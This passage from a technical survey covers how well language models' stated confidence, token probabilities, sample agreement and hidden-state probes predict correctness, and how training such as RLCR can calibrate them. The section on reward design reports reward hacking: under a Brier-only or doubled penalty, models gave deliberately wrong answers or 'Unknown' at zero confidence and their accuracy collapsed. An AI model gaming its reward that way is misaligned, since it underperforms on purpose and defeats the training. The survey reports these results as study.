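The bunching also appears on other tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) had models read values off charts and scored 102 answers from each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol but stated 89% on average. An operator who switched between these models without changing the threshold would get a different error rate, a different coverage, or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro had tied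 for the best Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

The most extreme overconfidence in a recent strong model comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try to settle them. Excluding flawed and already solved entries, the list contained 87 conjectures. The model gave these an average probability of 0.617 and settled 9 of them, or 10%.

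The stated probabilities were still somewhat informative. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75 (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%). The AUROC was 0.714, with a standard error of about 0.1 because there were only nine successes. The design makes the overconfidence look worse than it would on an ordinary mix of problems, because a list of conjectures that a model predicts it will settle tends to include those whose difficulty it has most underestimated.

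Small models do much worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models, including Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the token probability on the same questions. Some replies contained no number that software could read. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the same Gemma model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and 57% of those answers were right.

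### Is the number made up?

The sceptical view is that a stated confidence is just more text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people talk about being sure, but not how often such talk is justified. The bunching of stated scores fits this view well. People write "I'm 95% sure" more often than "I'm 37% sure", so a model that imitated them would favour high, round numbers whatever the question.

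The effect of wording is also consistent with this. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, added different notes to a request for confidence and tested them on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. With no note, the model typically stated 95% to 100%. A note telling it to assume it was likely to be wrong lowered this to about 10% to 20%. The model and the maths problems were the same, so at least one of those ranges is a poor estimate of its chance of being right.

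This evidence is about the level of the numbers, though, and a note that lowered them all equally would leave the ranking intact. Rounding doesn't prove that the model invents its numbers either, since a weather forecaster who only says 70%, 80% or 90% may have good reasons for each choice. Rounding does limit the choice of thresholds, as Sun and colleagues found.

AUROC tests more directly whether stated confidence tracks correctness. The four-billion-parameter Gemma scored 0.55 in Cacioli's experiment, barely above the 0.5 of random scores, so its stated confidence carried almost no information about whether its answers were right. But GPT-4 averaged 0.63 on questions where GPT-3 scored 0.51, and a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reached 0.71 on trivia in a study described below. Stated confidence from larger models therefore carries some information about correctness, though usually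 less than the precise-looking percentages suggest.

### Looking inside the model

Several teams in 2026 tried to trace how a model produces the confidence it states. At each layer, a language model holds a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A **linear probe** is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to predict something such as whether the answer is right. If the probe predicts well on new cases, the hidden state contains that information in a simple form. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and moving a hidden state in that direction raises the probe's prediction.

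**Steering** tests cause and effect. The experimenter adds a multiple of some direction v to the hidden state h while the model is running,

h′ = h + αv

and checks whether the output changes as α grows.

Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict how often a model would solve a question over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the probes explained about 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. They then measured the cosine between the two probes' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5-7B before post-training, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has a good estimate of its own accuracy but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

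The cosine alone can't establish this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are also nearly at right angles. Perpendicular probes can also make the same predictions. For example, if two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only the first is perpendicular to one that reads only the second, but their predictions are the same.

Miao and Ungar's follow-up tests are more convincing. They removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, and the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, depending on the layer. The strongest correlation they could find between the accuracy and confidence directions was 0.40. Accuracy and stated confidence therefore seem only weakly linked in this model. These tests don't establish that the model has an estimate of its own accuracy, since a probe trained on labelled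 questions may have learned only which kinds of question are hard.

Steering along the stated-confidence direction worked as expected, moving Mistral-7B's average confidence on maths problems from 65% down to 23% or up to 99%. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to choose how far to steer on each question, which cut Mistral's ECE from 0.351 to 0.033. The useful information in the stated confidence then comes from the probe, so an operator who can read hidden states could skip the steering and use the probe's output as the score, as Alves and Vermeersch did with their classifier.

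They also found that when the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asks for the confidence first, and they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The request for a solution may interfere with the confidence rating, but the experiment doesn't show that reasoning does.

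In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked when a model computes its confidence. It might do so only on request, or it might assess the answer while producing it, store the result, and read it out later. The team works at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma. They studied the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, mostly on trivia, with confidence expressed in verbal grades.

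They focused on the line break right after the answer. A model of this kind reads from left to right, so the hidden state at the line break can't depend on a request for confidence that comes later. Three experiments point to storage there:

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, while steering at the next token did nothing.
- When the experimenters took the line-break state from a low-confidence question and put it into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed.
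- With a short prompt, preventing the final position from reading the line break changed about 21% of the stated values. Preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

This is good evidence that the number isn't computed from scratch when the request arrives. But 21% is far from all, and Kumaran and colleagues accept that other routes may contribute. With their longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information passed through the many tokens in between.

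They also found that the token probabilities of the answer explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the stored state explained 38%. They take this as a sign of a richer assessment, but stated confidence was slightly less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

These results conflict less with Miao and Ungar's than they first appear to. Kumaran and colleagues asked a larger, post-trained model to rate an answer it had already given, whereas Miao and Ungar's main comparison used a forecast from a smaller model without post-training. A model may well store an assessment of its answer, but that assessment could be inaccurate, or the model's stated confidence could reflect only part of it. Cacioli's results suggest that stated confidence does omit some of this information. Stated confidence scored 0.55, while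 probes of the hidden states scored between 0.62 and 0.84 on the same answers, though the probes had the advantage of being trained on labelled answers.

Part of the loss may come from components inside the model that push the number up. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took prompts containing wrong answers from two three-billion-parameter models, replaced each wrong answer with the right one, and kept the cases where the model then became less confident. They compared the model's internal signals in the two versions and found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that accounted for roughly three quarters of the model's preference for high numbers over low ones. Steering the top ten components cut ECE on trivia from 0.49 to 0.11 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in the other.

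Pushing every number down towards the model's accuracy would also lower ECE, so this doesn't show that the numbers became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Because the cases were selected, the components also may not explain overconfidence in general. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that both right and wrong answers ended with most of the probability on high digits until further training separated them.

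Nearly all of this work uses open models of 3 to 27 billion parameters and questions with short, checkable answers. Outside researchers can't run the same experiments on GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 because their hidden states aren't public.

### Testing a stated 0.95

For a pipeline, how well the stated confidence has matched the model's accuracy matters more than where the number comes from. Suppose the support desk has 500 old messages and a record of which team ended up handling each. The model states 95% confidence for 400 of them and picks the right team for 348 (87%). For the other 100, it states 80% or less and picks the right team for 60.

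The stated 95% overstates the model's accuracy, but it is still useful for routing because the model errs on 13% of messages in the high group and 40% in the low group. If a review costs $1 and an error costs $20, acting on the high group without review would cost an average of 0.13 × $20 = $2.60 per message, so a person should check those messages despite the 95%. If an error costs $5, acting without review costs an average of $0.65 per message in the high group and $2 in the low group, so the desk should automate the high group and review the low group.

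As with token probabilities, the operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, settings or prompt, even one that looks harmless, such as adding "be careful, these customers are important". The operator should send replies with no readable number to a person and count them as reviewed cases when calculating coverage.

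## Which confidence signal best separates right answers from wrong ones?

Token probability and stated confidence can each come from a single request. Agreement among repeated samples takes several requests, since it measures how often the model gives the same answer to the same question. A hidden-state probe needs access to the model's internal activations, which it uses to predict whether an answer is right.

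| Signal | Access needed | Model calls per case | Labelled cases needed to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 | None |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1 | None |
| Agreement among samples | Text | 2 to 10 | None |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states, so usually an open-weight model | 1 | A few hundred or more |

### Agreement among repeated samples

Self-consistency takes the model's most common answer over repeated runs and uses that answer's share of the runs as the confidence score. If the model names billing in eight of ten runs on the payout message, the answer is billing and the score is 0.8. With five runs on a yes/no question, the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

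Written replies are harder to count because two replies can say the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping replies by meaning:

1. Sample several replies to the same prompt. They used ten.
2. Take the replies one at a time and compare each with the groups formed so far. A second language model judges whether the new reply implies the old one and the old one implies the new one, given the question. If both hold, the reply joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
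3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the provider hides probabilities, use the share of replies in each group instead, which worked about as well.
4. Compute the entropy of the group probabilities, −Σ p ln p. A low value means that the model keeps giving the same answer.

Suppose the support desk asks why a payout failed and gets ten differently worded replies. Six give a wrong account number as the cause, three a daily limit and one a frozen account. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. Treating every wording as a separate answer would give ln 10 ≈ 2.30, the highest possible value for ten replies, even if all ten gave the same cause. For a fixed set of labels, such as the four teams, steps 2 and 3 reduce to counting the labels.

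Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with answers of about a sentence. Entropy without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69, P(True) 0.70 and a classifier on the hidden states 0.69. The models were from the Llama 2 generation, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones. The grouping can also go wrong, as when it separated replies that gave a full launch date from replies that gave only the year, which made the model look uncertain about something it had right.

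More seriously, agreement can't detect consistent errors. If a model always mistakes a certain bank error code for a software fault, all ten runs will name the technical team and the score will be 1. Taking more samples won't reveal the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say their method only targets arbitrary errors, which change from run to run.

### Probes of hidden states

To turn a linear probe into a confidence score, the operator records the hidden state h at a fixed token for some hundreds of old messages, labels each pick right or wrong, and uses logistic regression to fit the weights w and the constant b in

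p(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form. If w·h + b is 2 for a new message, the score is 0.88. The model computes h anyway, so once the probe is trained, the score takes very little extra computation.

The layer a probe reads matters a lot. The weakest and strongest probes in Cacioli's experiment both read the last token of the answer, but the weakest read the first layer and the strongest read a middle one.

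The token at which a confidence score is read determines what the score can measure. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the hidden state after the question, before the model had written anything. In open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions better than the model's stated confidence did. But a probe at that point gives the same score to every answer the model might go on to write. If the model gets a question right in seven runs out of ten, the best possible score is 0.7 for all ten, including the three failures.

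Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that this average success rate is often the better target, for example when deciding how many attempts to make at a question. They found that probes struck a good balance between accuracy and the compute needed to run them. To decide whether to accept one particular answer, though, it makes more sense to read the model's internal state after the answer.

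It is less clear what a probe has learned. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree, an idea that goes back to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024). They compared each probe with a classifier given only which words the question contained. On factual questions, the word classifier did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases at the first layer where the probe became useful. The probe's best layer beat the word classifier in every case, but picking the best of 21 layers after the fact overstates the probe's advantage. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for states read early in the reasoning. These states added little to a baseline that included question difficulty, although they could still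 distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

An operator should therefore compare any probe with a plain text classifier and expect the probe to do worse on new kinds of input. Farquhar and colleagues' hidden-state classifier did worse when they trained it on one question set and tested it on another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but failed between different ones. This fits with how the trivia probes succeeded on other knowledge questions.

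### Results on the same questions

For short factual answers, the token probabilities from a single generation can replace repeated sampling. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) computes the entropy H of the 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token of the answer. Its confidence score is 1 − H/ln 100, which is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. On 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score's average AUROC was 0.82. Agreement by meaning scored 0.79 and needed eleven generations instead of one, and stated confidence scored 0.70. The first-token score's lead over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and question set, so it is safest to treat the two as equally good at separating right answers from wrong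 ones.

That shortcut depends on the first token committing the model to an answer. When a model reasons first, the token probability at the end is nearly always close to 1, so the operator needs another signal. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. When they used several runs, they averaged the stated confidence of the runs that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the plain average of that number and the agreement between runs. The table shows AUROC.

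| Score | Maths | Science and engineering | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both combined, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both combined, 8 runs | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

On average, combining stated confidence with agreement across two runs separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal alone did with eight runs. This is likely because two runs can only agree or disagree, so most questions tie with an agreement score of 1, and stated confidence can break those ties. There were exceptions to the averages, such as law questions, where stated confidence stayed below 0.60 regardless of the number of runs, while agreement reached 0.67.

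Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions and found that calibration and separation pointed in opposite directions. Their analysis splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score ≈ calibration error − resolution + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy, and resolution measures how far the accuracy within each group of similarly scored answers differs from a. A score that puts every answer in one group has a resolution of zero. The models were right 28% of the time, so a(1 − a) was about 0.20 for every signal.

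| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence. Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error because its scores stayed near the overall accuracy after recalibration. The probe might have done better if it had been trained to predict correctness instead of disagreement. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family and had at most 7 billion parameters.

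Stated confidence may not be a single signal. The models in the study rated their answers both as a number from 0 to 100 and on a five-step verbal scale, and the rank correlation between the two ratings was 0.13. An operator who changes the scale may therefore get a different ordering of the same cases.

Small comparisons can't settle which signal is best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, but stated confidence gave the better risk–coverage curve. All the differences were within the margin of error.

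### How many thresholds a score offers

Sun and colleagues, who found that stated confidence offers few usable thresholds, tested seven confidence scores on 25 pairings of nine models with three sets of yes/no questions. One score was the model's stated confidence. The other six each combined the responses to ten requests per case. These requests were either rewordings of the question or narrower sub-questions, such as whether the passage explicitly supports the claim.

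Before comparing the scores, they converted every "no" with a confidence of c into a "yes" probability of 1 − c, as with Jev's answer about the refund. Suppose the operator asks whether each of two messages is about billing, and the model answers "no" at 0.95 for the first and "yes" at 0.55 for the second. If both numbers are read as the probability that the message is about billing, the first message wrongly ranks higher. The converted scores are 0.05 and 0.55, so the second message ranks higher, as it should.

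The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), averaged over the models. PR-AUC measures how well a score ranks the "yes" cases above the "no" cases.

| Score | Calls | Reading questions | Sentence inference | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, converted | 1 | 0.930 | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Sub-questions, averaged | 10 | 0.844 | 0.462 | 0.813 |
| Sub-questions, weighted by logistic regression | 10 | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.835 |
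| The same, recalibrated | 10 | 0.857 | 0.912 | 0.835 |
| Rewordings, averaged | 10 | 0.895 | 0.587 | 0.847 |
| Rewordings, weighted by logistic regression | 10 | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| Best three sub-questions (a diagnostic, not a usable method) | 3 | 0.887 | 0.925 | 0.867 |

Random scores would get a PR-AUC of about 0.62 to 0.66, the share of "yes" cases, which Sun and colleagues call π. They normalise the measure as (PR-AUC − π)/(1 − π), so that random scores get about 0. Stated confidence averaged 0.80 on this scale, ranging from 0.41 to 0.95, and they conclude that it ranks cases surprisingly well.

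The 0.80 measures how well the scores separate "yes" from "no", not right answers from wrong ones. A model that is usually right and always states 90% gets converted scores of 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no", which separate the two classes well even though its confidence carries no information about which answers are mistaken. The normalisation also seems to overrate coarse scores. GPT-5-nano gave every case the same confidence, yet its PR-AUC of 0.81 to 0.83 normalises to about 0.50 on a scale where a useless score should get 0. So the 0.80 doesn't contradict the weak AUROCs that Xiong and colleagues found for stated confidence.

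For routing, a confident "no" is as useful as a confident "yes", so the operator thresholds the larger of s and 1 − s, where s is the converted score. For stated confidence, this measure took between 1 and 13 distinct values, depending on the pair. With so few values, a support desk that wants 70% coverage may have to choose between 40% and 95%. For example, out of 1,000 messages, the model might state 95% confidence for 400, 90% for 550 and 80% for 50. To reach 70%, the desk could pick 300 of the 550 tied messages at random, but those would on average contain mistakes at the same rate as the ones it left out.

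When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence scores to three decimals, PR-AUC fell in all six pairs they tried, in one case from 0.936 to 0.580. Combining ten calls, however, produced finer-grained scores. The recalibrated sub-question score had a median of 228 distinct values and a maximum of 282, and typically only 3% of cases shared the most common value.

The extra calls gave finer control more reliably than they improved decisions. The weighted sub-questions beat stated confidence on PR-AUC in 4 of 25 pairs, and the weighted rewordings did so in 9. Most of the gains were in weak models, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama that rose from 0.80 to 0.95 on sentence inference. For models above about 90% accuracy, the average change was −0.048. Sun and colleagues also computed the area under the risk–coverage curve, which does depend on whether answers are right or wrong. On that measure,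 stated confidence won in 12 pairs and the recalibrated sub-questions won in 10.

Token probabilities gave more confidence levels with only one call per case, but only two of the nine models exposed them. Between 65% and 94% of the raw scores were above 0.99, so thresholds in steps of 0.005 could hardly separate them. Dividing the logits by a temperature spreads the scores out. A temperature of 4, for example, turns 0.999 into 0.85 and 0.99999 into 0.95. For GPT-4o-mini, rescaling raised the coverage available at a 5% error rate from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%. It didn't change the order of the cases, so it wouldn't increase coverage for an operator who can set a threshold at any decimal place.

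### Why studies disagree about the winner

Kim and Kang also measured stated confidence for the same answers whose token probabilities they had compared across prompts. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70. This was higher than the 0.57 for token probability measured after the bare question, but lower than the 0.76 for token probability measured after the prompt that had produced the answer.

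The better of the two signals changed in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only cases where the margin of error ruled out a tie both before and after the change. The signal with the better expected calibration error (ECE) also changed in 8 combinations. Requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowered accuracy, which changed the ECE gap between the two signals by 0.18 when token probability came from the bare question and by less than 0.01 when it came from the original prompt.

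This helps to explain why three earlier studies seem to contradict each other. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, but they estimated those probabilities from agreement among ten samples, and stated confidence had almost no advantage beyond calibration. Xiong and colleagues found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. Ni and colleagues (2024) found token probability better than stated confidence on less common questions. Only Ni's team measured token probability directly, and they did so after a prompt that also asked the model whether it was certain. The three studies therefore compared different pairs of signals and tested partly different properties. They also used different models and questions, so Kim and Kang's results can't show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement alone.

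Neither token probability nor stated confidence should be used to judge answers from another source unless it has been tested separately for that purpose. Kim and Kang gave models a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The models' stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for the correct answer on average, and in 68% of pairs it was the same or lower.

### A test on student answers

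Automated grading is a good practical test because a school can let the model mark the answers it grades with high confidence and leave the rest to a teacher. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) used seven open models of 4 to 120 billion parameters to judge whether more than 22,000 student answers met a marking criterion. The table shows averages for the four largest models.

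| Signal | Calls | AUROC, chemistry | AUROC, general science | AUROC, circuits | Coverage at 10% error, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.635 | 31% |
| Token probability | 1 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.618 | 20% |
| Agreement among five samples | 5 | 0.563 | 0.550 | 0.539 | 0.4% |

Stated confidence had the lowest ECE on every dataset, averaging 0.166 across all models, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probability. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend it on that basis. Part of its advantage may come from the rating scale. The models rated themselves from 1 to 10, and the formula (rating − 1)/9 turns a 9 into 0.89 and an 8 into 0.78. This pulls overconfident scores down towards the models' accuracy of 70% to 79%, and neither of the other signals got a similar correction. Token probability was slightly ahead at ranking right answers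 above wrong ones for large models on two of the three datasets.

Agreement failed because the five samples hardly varied. All five votes were the same for 89.5% of the answers, so even the strictest threshold accepted about nine answers in ten, and too many of those were wrong. Agreement therefore has the same granularity problem, and it also requires five samples per question instead of one.

None of the signals was good enough to automate much of the marking. At a 5% error rate, the best combination of model, signal and dataset allowed 19.5% of the answers to be marked without a teacher. Gabriel and Wang's AUROC of 0.82 on trivia is a poor guide to performance on marking tasks like this one, where models err more by misjudging an answer than by missing a fact.

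### Choosing by access and budget

If the provider returns only text and the budget covers one call, stated confidence is the only one of the four signals available. If the threshold applies to the probability of "yes", the operator should convert the stated confidence to that probability. The operator should also count how many distinct values the stated confidence takes before promising a particular coverage.

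When only the model's text output is available and a second call is possible, it is worth running a reasoning model twice and averaging the agreement between the two answers with the model's stated confidence. Going from two runs to eight adds less than the second run did, and each run requires a full chain of reasoning. Combining ten rewordings of the prompt with learned weights requires labelled cases, and makes sense mainly for a weak model or where fine control over coverage justifies the extra calls. Semantic entropy suits free-form answers when there are no labels to train on.

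Token probabilities are the best signal to try first if they are available and the model answers without reasoning. They require one call, rank short answers about as well as ten samples do, and allow many more thresholds than stated confidence.

An operator who runs an open-weight model and has a few hundred labelled cases can add a probe at almost no running cost. The probe is the only one of the four signals that learns from past mistakes, so it may catch an error that the model makes every time, if the labelled cases include similar ones.

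## Can a language model be trained to report calibrated confidence?

Training works well on cases that resemble the training data. On other cases it usually helps less, and it does little about wrong answers that the model gives every time. All the methods below change the model's weights, so an operator needs an open-weight model or a provider that has already done the training.

### Targets from the model's own success rate

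Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on its accuracy for each type of question. Newer work takes a target from each individual question. At the support desk, this would work as follows:

1. Run the model ten times on each old message and count how often it picks the right team.
2. Turn the count into a percentage, such as 70% for seven out of ten.
3. Fine-tune the model on the message, an answer and that percentage, so that it learns to state the number in a single run.

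Cacioli tried this on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with 2,000 trivia questions, following a preregistered plan. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions where the model's most common answer was right. Most of these had a target confidence of 95%, so the model could fit the data well by always stating 95%. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. Under the plan, the experiment was to end there.

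Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, which was not part of the plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. When the same targets were shuffled among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the gain came from matching the targets to the right questions, not from practice with the format. But the model's stated confidence was closer to a yes/no flag than a probability. It stated 5% for 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for 498 answers, of which 77% were right. It probably favored these extremes because Gemma got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong, so few training targets fell in between.

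Accuracy still dropped to 50%. The filtered version lost just as much, so learning wrong answers can't be the whole explanation. The skill also carried over only weakly to a general-knowledge test, where AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616.

Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, but the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten were right, which requires the answer key. An operator has no answer key for a new message, so the comparison overstates what repeated sampling would achieve.

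### Special confidence tokens

*Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens* (Chuang, Sarma and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-REF, a method that adds two tokens to the model's vocabulary, meaning "confident" and "unconfident", instead of using percentages. The model first answers the training questions. Software then adds the "confident" token after each right answer and the "unconfident" token after each wrong one, and the model trains on the result. The training signal excludes the words of the wrong answers, so the model learns to flag a mistake without becoming more likely to make it.

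The score is the probability of the "confident" token after a new answer, renormalised over the two tokens. This allows many more thresholds than a model that states only 5% or 95%.

Self-REF also lets the developer discard some of the wrong answers before training, which raises the scores. If the developer discards half of them, an answer with a 0.5 chance of being right should get a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67. The scores stay in the same order, but they need recalibration.

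The published calibration results for Self-REF are hard to interpret. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, it had the lowest or second-lowest ECE on all four question sets, between 0.019 and 0.090. Its Brier scores, from 0.254 to 0.400, were worse on every set than those of the answer probabilities from an ordinary fine-tuned model. The two measures are also inconsistent if ECE was computed with ten equal bins. An ECE of 0.019 would then limit the Brier score to about 0.32, but the set with that ECE had a Brier score of 0.400. Chuang and colleagues may have used a different definition or fewer bins. They designed Self-REF for routing, where it beat the four alternatives they tested.

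### Adding confidence to the reward

Reinforcement learning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the payout message belongs to billing with probability 0.6, to technical with probability 0.3, and to sales with probability 0. The table shows the average reward for four responses under three reward schemes.

| Response | Correctness only | Brier penalty only | Both |
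|---|---|---|---|
| Billing, 99% confident | 0.60 | −0.39 | 0.21 |
| Billing, 60% confident | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Technical, 30% confident | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| Sales, 0% confident | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If training rewards only correctness, the answer "billing" earns 0.60 on average whatever confidence the model states, so training does not encourage the model to report doubt. It also favours guessing, because a guess with a 0.1 chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

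Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two terms in a method called RLCR. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = z − (q − z)²

For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the formula for the expected Brier score gives an average reward of

p − (p − q)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (p − q)²

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving its most likely answer.

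The balance between the two terms affects what the model learns. With the Brier penalty alone, the highest-scoring response in the table is to send the message to sales with 0% confidence, because a deliberate mistake is easy to predict. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model with only this penalty, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets.

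Doubling the penalty in RLCR changes the best average reward for a genuine attempt from p² to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns a reward of 0, so it scores better on questions that the model would usually get wrong. Accuracy fell on questions that required combining several documents, some of which had been removed. It dropped from 21% to 10% on the hardest third or so of cases and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward hardly changed accuracy on one maths set but reduced it to nearly zero on another.

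Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar set of multi-document questions, called HotpotQA, and tested it on six other sets as well.

| Training | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
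| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training for correctness alone left the stated confidence useless for ranking answers. The model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, as it would if the model always stated 100% confidence. RLCR fixed most of this with almost the same accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). On maths, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier matched that ECE and ranked answers better (AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67), but it is a second seven-billion-parameter model that has to run on every case.

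The RLCR model also writes an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a number, which raises its average reply length on HotpotQA to 249 tokens. When told to skip the analysis, it used 113 tokens and had an ECE of 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE just slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain comes from the reward.

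In April 2026, Guo and colleagues reported similar gains with a reward of 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, since 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.358 would produce a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to give right answers generally higher confidence than wrong ones, as well as to lower its confidence overall. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

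They also trained a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure, so that software could look up a fact. The reward was highest for a right answer without the marker and lowest for a wrong answer without it. Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about two in five still had no warning. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of replies that ended with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, which may explain much of the gain in accuracy.

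TypeSafe calls its training method for Jev "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions", but *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that the details are not public. It also notes that reinforcement learning is unnecessary when the right label is known for every training case, because training directly on a proper scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less noise. A support desk, for example, does not need reinforcement learning if it has records of which team handled each message and its model picks a team without reasoning first.

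### Why old habits persist

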